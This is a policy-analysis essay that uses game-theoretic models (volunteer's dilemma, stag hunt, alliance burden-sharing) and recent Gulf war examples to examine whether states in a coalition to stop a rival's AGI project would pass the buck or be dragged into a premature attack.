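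Patell and Guest place the work of Burdette and Demelash, two researchers at the American research organization RAND, at the other extreme. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applied it to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite them to support the view that neither China nor the United States would readily go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless.

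Another RAND researcher gives more practical reasons for doubt in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. They also have no obvious threshold at which to attack.

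These reasons are strong when the war would be between superpowers, but weaker if X belongs to a smaller state without nuclear weapons, because the coalition might then have far fewer targets to hit and much less retaliation to fear.

Some of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about what leaders will believe. The newsletter Import AI discussed the revised version of the RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* and summarized the paper's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI." If that is right, war could be unlikely today because few leaders hold the belief, and it could become more likely as they learn more. Import AI notes that people who advise governments could therefore increase the danger by explaining how powerful AI may become. According to the newsletter, most people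 would say that leaders should be told anyway, but this answer does not settle the matter.

### How partners could split

Patell and Guest identify three claims a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to destroy the rival's independence (which they call "trampling"). They present these doubts as a reason for hope, because the United States would have less to prove to a rival that held them.

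Within a coalition, the same doubts could cause trouble. Suppose that B, C and D each multiply three probabilities to get the chance that X will lead to their subjection. Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The numbers are invented:

| | A decisive advantage is possible | X is on track to get one | X's owner would use it to subdue others | Chance of subjection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
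| **B** | 20% | 90% | 80% | 14% |
| **C** | 80% | 20% | 90% | 14% |
| **D** | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14% |

The three governments are equally afraid, so they may think they agree. Then their spies discover that X is certain to reach AGI within months. B's estimate of the chance of domination rises only to 16 percent and D's to 18 percent, but C's jumps to 72 percent. If domination would be ten times as bad as war and an attack has a 50 percent chance of working, attacking is justified only if the chance of domination is at least 20 percent. C now wants to join A at once, while B and D still want to wait.

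C may suspect B and D of passing the buck, although they have honestly drawn different conclusions from the same report. More intelligence about X's progress would not persuade them. B would need evidence that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent or do something equally drastic. D would need a reason to distrust X's owner, and until then it might listen to the owner's offers.

D's trust might not last. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may expect the leader to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach, partly because no official has ever held that much power. New people may also take over the leader's government. If D came to think that X's owner was as likely as not to abuse its advantage, D's estimate would rise from 18 to 45 percent. But D could come to think this only when X was nearly finished and an attack was less likely to work.

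Members might also disagree about how long the advantage would last. Patell and Guest note that a rival may expect to catch up eventually, and so need to believe in the leader's restraint only until then. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to become more resilient to whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A coalition member that adopted a similar strategy would have less reason to risk a war over X, regardless of who else would fight.

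Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give everyone similar expectations. A restraint coalition could hardly want a faster race, but its members could share more of what they know. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information about advanced AI's risks and capabilities and to explore testing models together, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Such agreements could narrow disagreements about how far X had progressed, but would do much less to settle what its owner intended.

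## What a partner weighs before joining: a worked model

Whether B joins A's attack on project X depends on how much B fears X and on how much difference B's help would make. A simple invented model can separate these two factors. It treats B as a government that joins if the expected loss from joining is smaller than the expected loss from standing aside.

Political scientists have modeled ordinary wars in a similar way. Kim's *Third-Party Participation in Wars* (1991) describes a model by Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita in which a state is less likely to join a war if others are likely to join. Yamamoto and Bremer had argued that one major power's entry makes other powers more likely to follow. Kim treats the contradiction as only apparent. In a coalition against X, others' participation could make a partner more or less likely to join, depending on how many attackers it takes to stop the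 project.

### The joining rule

Let L be B's loss if X succeeds, and c be B's loss from joining, including any from retaliation. B's marginal contribution, d, is how much its joining raises the coalition's chance of success.

Suppose L is 100, and A has a 30 percent chance of stopping X without B and a 50 percent chance with B. If B stands aside, it has a 70 percent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 70. If it joins, the expected loss falls to 50, but B also incurs c. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if c is less than 20, which is d (20 percent) times L. In general, B joins if d × L > c. A's chance of succeeding alone matters only because it limits d. If A is 98 percent likely to succeed alone, B can add at most two percentage points.

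| B's loss if X succeeds (L) | Cost of joining (c) | B joins if its help adds more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 percentage points |

A belief in decisive advantage raises L, which moves B from the first row to the second and makes it much more willing to fight. But the owner of such a valuable project may also retaliate much harder, which would put B in the third row. B would then fear X ten times as much as in the first row but be no more willing to join.

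L already includes B's doubts about whether X's success would lead to subjection. c covers only the extra harm B would suffer by joining. If A's bombers fly from bases in B, X's owner may attack B whatever B decides, so B has less to lose by joining.

In Christensen and Snyder's account, faith in attack raised d as well as L in 1914, because states thought an ally would collapse without their help, and faith in defense lowered both in the 1930s. Since L and d moved together, it is hard to tell from the two wars which mattered more. With AGI, L could rise without d, because fear of subjection raises L whether or not A needs help.

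### When A would go alone

A high d also gives B influence, because A may not dare to attack without B. Whether B can use that influence depends on L.

Suppose that A has a 10 percent chance of stopping X alone and a 70 percent chance with B, and that each loses 50 if it attacks. If L is 100 for both, attacking alone would save A only 10 on average, so A will not attack until B agrees. B can insist on more spying or diplomacy first.

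If L is 1,000, attacking alone saves A 100 on average, so A will attack with or without B, even though it will probably fail. B can no longer make A wait. It can either give up 50 to join, which saves it 600, or stand by while A probably fails. B therefore joins, even if it thinks the attack is premature.

This is chain-ganging, and the belief in a decisive advantage produces it mainly by changing A's behavior. B would join an attack already under way with or without that belief, because even when L is 100, helping spares B a loss of 60 in exchange for a loss of 50. But A is willing to start an attack with such a low chance of success only when the stakes are higher.

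### When one attacker is enough

The size of d depends on how many states it takes to stop X. Economists draw a similar distinction among public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. The supply of a "best-shot" good depends on the largest single contribution, and the supply of a "weakest-link" good on the smallest. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected the most free riding with best-shot goods and the least with weakest-link ones. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this.

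The research group AI Impacts (2016) listed asteroid defense as an example of the first kind and securing nuclear materials as an example of the second. A restraint coalition could need both kinds, because one member might be able to wreck X alone, but a single member that secretly built its own AGI could undo everyone else's restraint.

If any one state can stop X, the members face what the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants one member to act but nobody wants to be the one who does. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) connected it with bystanders at an emergency who each leave the rescue to someone else.

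If A attacks and the rest stand aside, no state gains by changing course alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. A would rather bear c than lose L, and the others get what they want without bearing it. The same is true whichever member attacks, so five states have five of these equilibria to choose from.

If they can't agree on one, and nothing distinguishes them, each may act unpredictably. The chance that each abstains follows in four steps:

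1. Let q be the probability that any one of the n states abstains.
2. A state that attacks pays c for certain.
3. A state that abstains loses L only if the other n − 1 all abstain too, so its expected loss is q^(n−1) × L.
4. It will leave its choice to chance only if the two costs are equal. So q^(n−1) = c/L, which gives q = (c/L)^(1/(n−1)).

This is the same joining rule, with d = q^(n−1), because a state's attack makes a difference only if no other state attacks. The chance that all n states abstain is q^n.

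| Members | c/L | Each abstains | Nobody attacks | Two or more attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 84% | 42% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 56% | 5.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 32% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 77% | 7.7% | 70% |

When X's success would be far worse for members than retaliation, they still hope that others will act, but they almost never all stand aside. A more likely problem is that several members attack separately, which could expose one another's spies or look to X's owner like the start of a general war. Buck-passing seriously endangers the coalition mainly when retaliation would be nearly as bad as X's success. With c at half of L, all five stand aside 42 percent of the time.

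As the coalition grows, each member becomes less likely to act, and the chance that nobody acts rises slightly but never exceeds c/L. Each state's expected loss is exactly c, the same as if it had attacked, so no state gains by betting that others will attack. Diekmann found that the game has a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if players can communicate freely.

People seem to be more willing to act than the formula predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested it on 301 students in Mannheim. In groups of five, when acting cost half the benefit, 72 percent abstained rather than the predicted 84. At that rate, all five would abstain about 19 percent of the time, less than half as often as the formula predicts. Students playing for small sums of money are a poor guide to how governments would act when facing war, but the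 formula may well exaggerate the danger that nobody acts.

### When it takes every member

Now suppose the coalition can stop X only by cutting off its supply of chips, and one member selling to X would defeat the embargo. B's participation then makes a difference only if all the other members take part. If each of them does so with probability r, d is r^(n−1), and B joins if r^(n−1) × L > c, or equivalently if r > (c/L)^(1/(n−1)).

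That is the same expression as before, and with five members and c/L at 0.1, it comes to 56 percent in both games. B acts if it thinks each of the others is more than 56 percent likely to stand aside when one attacker is enough, or to take part when all five are needed. If there were ten members and all were needed, B would have to think each of the others was more than 77 percent likely to take part.

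Higher stakes lower the probability that B must assign to each other member joining, to 32 percent for five members when c/L is 0.01, but they cannot remove the risk of failure. If B expects nobody else to join, B loses c by joining and achieves nothing, so everyone staying out is an equilibrium however large L is. Everyone joining is also an equilibrium as long as L exceeds c. The book *The Stag Hunt* discusses the same problem using hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each hunter's rational choice depends on what that hunter expects the others to do, and cooperation is harder to achieve in a larger group.

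*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence in similar terms. Two states would rather cooperate than race, but if one races, the other does better by racing too. The rivals in that model are deciding whether to hold back, whereas B is deciding whether to help enforce a ban.

B would gladly have joined the failed embargo if it had trusted the others, though from outside its absence may look like buck-passing. A promise to join only if the others do could help. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, compared ordinary contributions with ones that players get back if too few others contribute. For every equilibrium without refunds in which players choose unpredictably, they found a corresponding one with refunds and more expected contributors. An embargo that takes effect only after every member has signed works like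 a refund. Bombing doesn't, since a state can't take back an attack if its partners fail to join. Where one attacker is enough, a refund would make no difference, because an attack would never fail for lack of partners.

### When it takes three of five

An attack on X might well require several members but not all of them. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) analyze this case in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. In their model, a player's contribution changes the outcome only if the group is exactly one contribution short.

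Suppose an attack needs at least three of the five members to succeed. B's help is then decisive only if exactly two of the other four attack. With c/L at 0.1, B should join if it thinks each of them is between 15 and 85 percent likely to attack. Below that range, B expects the attack to fail even with its help, and above it, B expects the others to succeed without it. To recruit B, A would have to know which of these expectations is keeping B out, since news that D had joined could persuade B in the first case and make it less willing to join in the second.

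When c/L is 0.01, the range widens to between 4 and 96 percent, so a frightened B joins on almost any estimate of how likely each partner is to attack. When c/L is 0.5, there is no such range, because the chance that exactly two of the four partners attack is at most 37.5 percent. The members could then succeed only by agreeing in advance which three would attack.

### Unequal members, bargaining and second attempts

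The examples with several members assume that they are identical, which no real coalition's members would be. If some would lose less than others by attacking, the formula for leaving things to chance oddly implies that the state that would lose least is the most likely to abstain. Diekmann doubted that people would behave this way, and in pairs they did not. When acting cost one player 10 and the other 50, for a benefit of 100, the first abstained 5 percent of the time and the second 81 percent, which supports the common-sense view that the strongest member will act. But in groups of five, where acting cost one player 40 and the others 50, the stronger player abstained 70 percent of the time and the weaker ones 44 percent. A coalition should therefore not assume that a member with a slight advantage will act.

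The model also leaves out bargaining. If A is willing to attack but resents bearing the cost, the others could compensate it. A cost of 50 split among five states is 10 each. Even partial coordination would help. *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma* (Konrad, 2025) finds that when players coordinate within teams at no cost, the total payoff depends only on the number of teams. Five states acting separately expect to lose 5c in total, while two blocs would expect to lose 2c.

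Costs may also fall as more states take part. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) models costs that fall so steeply that a larger group can be more likely to act, provided the cost is low to begin with. The model fits naval patrols against pirates, where each country can guard a smaller area as more join. It fits the cost of retaliation less well, because X's owner could concentrate on the weakest attacker.

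The order in which governments declare themselves also matters. If one attacker is enough, the last government to decide is left to attack when the others have declined, so each has a reason to announce early that it will stay out. If every government must take part, the first can join safely, because each later one will see that the effort fails without it. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, likewise finds that order is critical when several potential victims can strike at raiders. The fewest raids occur when the least attractive targets decide first.

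All of this is harder if governments lie. A has a reason to understate its chance of succeeding alone, so that B will think its help is essential. If B wants to stay out, it has a reason to praise A's forces and exaggerate its own exposure to retaliation. However, uncertainty about how much each government would lose by acting is not always harmful. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, find that the chance of success may rise or fall as a group grows, but that its members are better off on average, presumably because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can act while losing little.

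Finally, the members might have to attack X more than once. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, an experiment with pairs of players, partners with equal costs mostly took turns volunteering, while in unequal pairs the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer. Members could also punish a partner that never helped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two AI firms may hold back because each expects the other to resume racing if it races, although this is harder to sustain when they can hide their progress. A could similarly threaten to restart its own AGI program unless B did its share.

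A might want to restart it anyway. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states choosing whether to pause or race to superintelligence, and find that a mutual pause is less stable when the winner gains more. So the belief that AGI gives a decisive advantage raises L and makes each member more willing to stop X, but it also raises the reward for leaving the coalition and building AGI first.

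## The case for chain-ganging: following the most aggressive partner

A member that stays in the coalition may still not get to choose when it fights. The argument that B, C, D and E would follow A into a premature attack on project X runs as follows:

1. If X succeeds, its owner will subject the members permanently.
2. The members cannot wait to see whether X will succeed, because by then they could no longer stop it.
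3. A's attack may fail without their help.
4. If A fails, they will face a project that is closer to AGI and an owner that regards them as enemies.

If all this is true, the partners have no good alternative to helping A once it has attacked. A knows this, so it won't believe their threats to stay out, and it can attack when it likes.

The argument takes for granted that some member wants to attack, which needs an explanation of its own.

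### Why a member would attack at all

Americans who want to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and argue that a rival government that thinks the same way would see an American project as a threat to its existence. In a shorter version, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), they write that China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action.

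The attack could be small. They mention cyberattacks, conventional strikes and even tactical nuclear weapons, and think a rival might expect a limited attack not to bring full-scale nuclear retaliation. The rival would have to attack before the project was finished, because no one could deter the owner once it had a decisive advantage. They also cite a war game about the race in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

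Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, it might hide its progress from them, or they might think they could still win. The first contradicts the usual reason for racing. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely, because such a large project would show up in energy use, construction and the movements of researchers. A rival might also keep up by stealing the leader's models, and so have less need to attack.

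A restraint coalition's promise not to build AGI makes an attack more likely. Its members can't reassure themselves that they may still win the race, and they can't use stolen models to keep up without breaking the promise.

Katzke and Futerman themselves are hopeful about cooperation. They think neither state would race unless it expected the other to, and suggest that the fear of war may be enough to enforce a treaty. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same.

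But 0 is a mild penalty for permanent subjection. If being left behind is worth −100, a state has to be about 93 percent sure of the other before it holds back. That threshold falls if a race would be nearly as disastrous as being left behind, which is close to what Katzke and Futerman argue. A government that agrees with them can hold back despite some doubt about its rivals. A government that fears subjection much more than a race needs to be surer of them, so it is the most likely to act as A does.

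Their argument concerns two superpowers, so while it helps to explain why A would attack, it doesn't show that anyone would follow.

### The premises, tried on five states

Suppose the five members have different things to offer. A has the bombers and long-range missiles. B hosts A's bases near X. C makes machines that every manufacturer of advanced chips needs, D has the best spies in X's country, and E has a large economy but nothing that A needs for an attack.

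The fear of permanent subjection gives all four partners a reason to want X to fail, but it gives them a reason to want A to win only if A would treat them better than X's owner would. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls a middle power's bet on a superpower patron a "Vassal's Wager". For the bet to succeed, the patron has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a ruinous war with its rivals, and then respect the weaker state's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If each step were 70 percent likely given the ones before, the bet would succeed about 24 percent of the time. B can therefore fear X as much as A does and still distrust A, particularly if A has kept its own AGI program.

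The claim that nobody can wait has better support. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a scenario in which states that are behind eventually realize that they are going to lose and that they have one last chance to prevent it. That realization depends on the leader's progress being predictable or visible. If X hides its progress well, the members may miss their last chance. If X progresses slowly, D's spies can keep watching and B can reasonably ask to wait another month.

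However, A can take that month away by attacking. X's owner will then know that it is a target and start scattering its computers and hunting for spies. The partners' best chance of stopping X may therefore come in the days just after an attack they opposed.

Whether A would fail without a partner's help depends on the partner. A may well need B's bases and D's intelligence, which puts those two in roughly the position of France and Russia in 1914. C's machines affect how many chips anyone can make over several years, so they would matter little in an attack next week. E can't change the outcome, and since a state should join only if its help matters enough to justify the losses, E would stay out. A chain gang of all five is therefore unlikely, but A, B and D could easily form one.

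The premise about what happens after a failed attack is the least certain. Such an attack might still set X back by months, and X's owner might take revenge only on A. B would then be safer staying out, and A should believe B's threat to do so. The argument therefore holds only if X's owner would blame the whole coalition.

### Needing A, or paying for what A did

B might need A as Germany needed Austria-Hungary in 1914 if A's nuclear weapons protect B or if A is the only state that could try again to stop X. B would then fight to save A, even if it disapproved of the attack.

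B might also suffer for A's attack whether or not it joined. This could happen even if B had no commitment to A, so it is entrapment but not chain-ganging in the strict sense. It happened to the Arab states of the Persian Gulf in 2026, after they had refused to let the United States attack Iran from their territory. The United States and Israel attacked anyway on February 28, and within hours Iran fired missiles and drones at American facilities in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and at civilian sites including Kuwait's airport, according to Semafor's *Gulf states are no longer bystanders in the US Israel Iran war*. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that Washington had given its Gulf partners no advance notice, although they were obvious targets.

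Oman kept the greatest distance. It called the war illegal and refused to give the attackers military or logistical support, according to the Stimson Center. Iran spared Oman on the first day, but facilities at two Omani ports were later attacked. Iran did not take responsibility for those attacks.

Some people in the region who had opposed the war soon argued that the United States had to finish it. Ebtesam Al-Ketbi, head of the Emirates Policy Center, had said that this was not the Gulf's war, but also said that leaving without victory would be "like abandoning an injured lion" (*US ignites Iran war, but Gulf Arab states pay the price*, Reuters in The Express Tribune, 2026). A's partners might reason the same way about a damaged X, and with more cause, since X's owner could recover and go on to build AGI.

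At least two Gulf states then went further. American officials said in May that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had secretly struck Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Saudi Arabia and UAE carried out secret attacks in Iran* (2026) reports that the two acted separately, in retaliation for Iran's attacks on them. But The Algemeiner's *UAE Carried Out Dozens of Airstrikes on Iran* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says the Emirates coordinated dozens of airstrikes with the United States and Israel. The first account looks like self-defense, and the second looks like joining A. In both, Iran's retaliation seems to have mattered more than any promise to Washington. H. A. Hellyer, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026), said the Emiratis had made clear that they did not want the war, but saw the region very differently after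 the first Iranian strikes.

The comparison is imperfect because Iran had no nuclear weapons and the Gulf states had not formed a coalition to attack it. Members of a restraint coalition would have publicly agreed to stop X, so X's owner would have more reason to treat them all as attackers. Semafor reports that some analysts thought Iran was hitting the Gulf states to push Washington back to negotiations. X's owner might likewise attack B because A was too dangerous to hit.

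A's bases could be enough to determine whether B joins. Suppose retaliation would do B 500 units of harm, and B's help would spare it 200 units on average by making X less likely to succeed. If joining raises the chance of retaliation from 5 to 60 percent, it adds 275 units of expected harm, so B stays out. If A's bases have already raised that chance to 50 percent, joining adds only 10 percentage points, or 50 units of expected harm, so B joins.

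To protect itself from this, B would have to send A's forces home well before any attack. A looser promise to A would not be enough, and Oman's experience suggests that even a clear refusal to help might not be.

### How partners could hold A back

Partners that can't credibly threaten to stay out of a war may still be able to withhold what A needs to start one. B could close its bases, D could stop sharing intelligence, and C could stop selling to A. Chatham House notes, for example, that the Dutch company ASML is the world's only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. If A were the United States and X were Chinese, the partners might have even more leverage. Forethought argues that the United States needs middle powers' help to beat China.

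Withholding something from A works if A needs it before attacking and can't replace it. Bases often don't meet both conditions. Spain refused to let the United States use jointly operated bases for attacks on Iran, and some of the American aircraft moved to Germany and France, according to Hvylya's *Starmer reversed course, Spain refused*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

Chip machines are much harder to replace, but cutting them off takes effect slowly. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that suppliers such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI program, but that superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls cutting off supply economically suicidal, but concedes that a desperate government might try it. C could use this leverage to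 punish A for keeping its own AGI program, but not to stop an attack planned for next week.

D is better placed, since A can't bomb data centers that it can't find. But if A is frightened enough to attack on poor intelligence, D will have made the attack less likely to succeed but won't have prevented it.

A partner that wants to stay out of a war also has to keep refusing to help after it starts. Britain initially barred the United States from using its bases against Iran. On March 1, the day after the war began, Prime Minister Keir Starmer let the United States use them against Iranian missiles. He explained that Iran had attacked countries that had not attacked it, and had hit airports and hotels where British citizens were staying, according to The Washington Times (2026). On March 20 the government extended the permission to strikes on missile sites threatening ships in the Strait of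 Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*.

British aircraft intercepted missiles but took no part in the strikes, which was far from chain-ganging. However, Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone can keep defensive missions separate from the rest of a war. An ally that agrees only to defensive missions may end up helping with the original attack.

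B has a much stronger reason to stay out if X's owner has nuclear weapons. Retaliation could then harm B as much as X's success would, and following A would look fatal. This objection holds if the weapons would survive A's attack and staying out would spare B. It is weaker if B already hosts A's forces, or if B's government considers nuclear war a risk worth taking to preserve its sovereignty, as Patell and Guest suggest some adversaries of the United States might. A also may not ask for much at first. B might agree to help with a cyberattack, which it thinks X's owner will tolerate, and have to decide about bombers only after the owner has retaliated.

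A might hold back of its own accord if it doubts that its partners will help. MIRI suggests that coalition members may need confidence in success before they commit their forces. This also fits Tierney's emphasis on allies restraining one another. Doubt should restrain A if it has little chance of succeeding alone and the stakes aren't high enough for it to gamble anyway.

But A may expect retaliation by X's owner to bring A's partners into the war. The United States attacked Iran without British bases or Gulf help, and received some of each after Iran retaliated. A government that remembered this might decide it didn't need to ask its partners first.

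### Escalation in unison

A coalition could try to settle in advance what its members owe one another. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organizations, have drafted an agreement that middle powers could start without any superpower. It is meant to push other states into an inspection system that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. A state that pursued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system would face penalties that grew with the danger. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions and broad embargoes, and finally isolate the state's economy completely. They would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right of self-defense against it.

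The proposal ties each penalty to a red line in AI research, and all coalition members would impose it together, which the proposal calls "escalation in unison." This is meant to let outsiders know beforehand which steps will bring which penalties, and to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

The agreement would take effect only once the signatories had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of the world's population. The drafters think a coalition of that size could put real pressure on a superpower, and that middle powers could reach the threshold without a superpower joining. Until then, governments could show one another that they were willing to take part, without immediately antagonizing a superpower or paying for an embargo too small to work.

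The population requirement would be harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have more than a fifth of world GDP but less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India or several other large developing countries to join them, and those countries' governments might see the danger differently.

The drafters hope that trade restrictions would make membership more attractive as the coalition grew, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining and the last holdouts were isolated. The drafters accept that this depends on starting early, because a superpower that thinks superintelligence is within reach may tolerate even complete economic isolation for a chance at total victory.

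The agreement would bind members tightly to one another on economic penalties, but it would also restrain A. If X has crossed only the line for targeted sanctions and A already wants to bomb it, B owes the coalition only sanctions, so it can stay out of the bombing without breaking its word. Under the vaguer promise in the original five-state example, A could accuse B of betrayal for refusing to join.

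The right of self-defense could have the opposite effect. The drafters say members may claim this right in extreme cases, which is different from having a duty to fight together. If X crossed the last line, A could attack without waiting for B and still say the coalition had authorized it. X's owner would see an attack that all five governments had approved in advance. B would not have to join, but it could hardly claim to be a bystander. MIRI's proposed treaty raises a similar problem because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it acknowledges states' right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations if other methods fail.

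Much would therefore depend on who decides that X has crossed a line. If each member can decide for itself, the most alarmed government in effect decides for everyone. If all must agree, the most doubtful member can block action even when A is right.

Leicht credits the agreement with being honest about what it would take for middle powers to influence superpowers' AI, but calls it an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that would greatly reward any member that defected. One of the drafters conceded in an online discussion that the United States could pressure members one at a time, and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. Such penalties might hold the coalition together, but would also make it harder for B to leave if it thought A was about to start a war. A safer design would let members use force only after a joint decision, as with an embargo, though A might then refuse to sign.

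## The case for buck-passing: leaving enforcement to others

Government B can fear project X as much as government A does and still do nothing about it. If A destroys X, B becomes as safe from X as if it had destroyed X itself. A may be able to destroy X alone, and X's owner will probably retaliate against whoever attacks. Because nobody knows when X will become dangerous, B also seems to risk little by waiting another month. C, D and E can reason the same way, so all four may leave the attack to A even though they all believe AGI would give X's owner a decisive advantage.

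### Relying on A instead of on defenses

Christensen and Snyder's buck-passers trusted defenses to hold, while B trusts A to attack in time. B can therefore pass the buck even if it believes that X's owner could conquer everybody later.

B has to assume both that A can stop X and that A will choose to. Stalin could take it for granted that France would fight, because he expected Germany to attack it and leave it no choice. X's owner has no need to attack anyone until it has AGI, so nothing forces A to fight.

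Buck-passing usually has two motives, avoiding the burden of fighting and gaining strength while others wear each other down. The first applies to B with little change. The second applies only if A destroys X. B might then be glad that the fight had weakened A, particularly if it distrusted A, but if X survived, that gain would soon be worthless.

### Why the largest ally pays most

B's best reason to expect A to act comes from economics. Safety from a common enemy is a public good for all the allies, and Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that the ally that values this good most will tend to contribute more than its share.

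They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that can buy defense at the same price. The following numbers are invented, but they follow the same logic:

| | First unit of defense | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worth to Big Atlantis** | 24 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| **Worth to Little Atlantis** | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

If each unit of defense costs 10, Big Atlantis would buy three on its own and Little Atlantis would buy one. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis benefits from Big Atlantis's three units. A fourth would be worth only 4 to it, so it buys nothing. Big Atlantis won't buy a fourth unit either, although the two countries together would value it at 12. Big Atlantis pays for all of the alliance's defense, and the alliance still has too little.

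Olson and Zeckhauser thought real alliances would be less lopsided, partly because a country that has already spent heavily on defense becomes more reluctant to spend more. NATO in 1964 roughly fitted the pattern. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defense, Germany 5.5 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defense was 0.49, a real but loose connection. Portugal had one of the smallest economies but spent 7.7 percent, largely because it was trying to suppress an independence movement in Angola.

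In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser (2015) recalled that his and Olson's superiors at the RAND Corporation had wanted an argument for making America's allies pay more. The two economists instead told them that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect. Critics cited by E-IR reply that large allies benefit from their spending, including by gaining influence over the others and forces they can use for their own purposes.

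Olson and Zeckhauser also explained why a large ally has trouble making the others contribute. Its strongest threat would be to stop defending them, but doing so could give the enemy an irreversible victory. A has the same problem because it can't credibly threaten to let X succeed. B can therefore refuse to help and still expect A to protect its own interests.

The theory fits an attack on X less well in one respect. A unit of defense costs Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis the same, but the main harm to a country that attacks X may come from retaliation, which could do more damage to a larger country. If A has ten times B's population, it might lose ten times as much both from X's success and from retaliation. A's size would then give it no stronger reason to act than B has. B should therefore expect A to act much more because A has the bombers than because it is larger.

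Olson and Zeckhauser also allowed that a country in an all-out war, or one that feels extremely insecure, may keep spending all it can on defense however much its allies provide. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side. Governments that truly expected permanent subjection might do the same, in which case the belief in a decisive advantage would make buck-passing less likely. But B would probably be less willing than Britain, which was already at war, because B would have to give up peace to join A.

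### If A wants AGI for itself

The state best able to stop X may also be among those best able to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." A government that wants to win such a race wants to slow down its rivals without slowing its own AI.

Such a government might still attack X, and would have an extra reason to, because it would gain the lead that X lost. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that private benefits of this kind make allies contribute more, so an alliance may keep working reasonably well even when its members distrust one another. But if A destroyed X and then built its own AGI, B would have avoided one war only to face the same danger from a stronger state, with fewer partners capable of stopping it.

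Unlike Big Atlantis, A can also threaten to restart its own AGI program unless the others help. B may believe the threat, since racing X would be much better for A than letting X win.

If A refuses to attack, a government that expects to be subjugated has a strong reason to attack instead. This is why, in the volunteer's dilemma, at least one member usually acts when each would lose far more if nobody acted than by acting itself. But the dilemma assumes that every member is able to act. In the example where B has bases, C makes chip machinery, D has spies and E has a large economy, none of them can replace A's bombers, so they could not attack in A's place however much they feared X.

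A's partners could still compensate it for attacking, with money or policy concessions. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that an ally can carry part of its burden through such concessions instead of supplying forces. A partner that did this would no longer be passing the buck, even if A did all the fighting.

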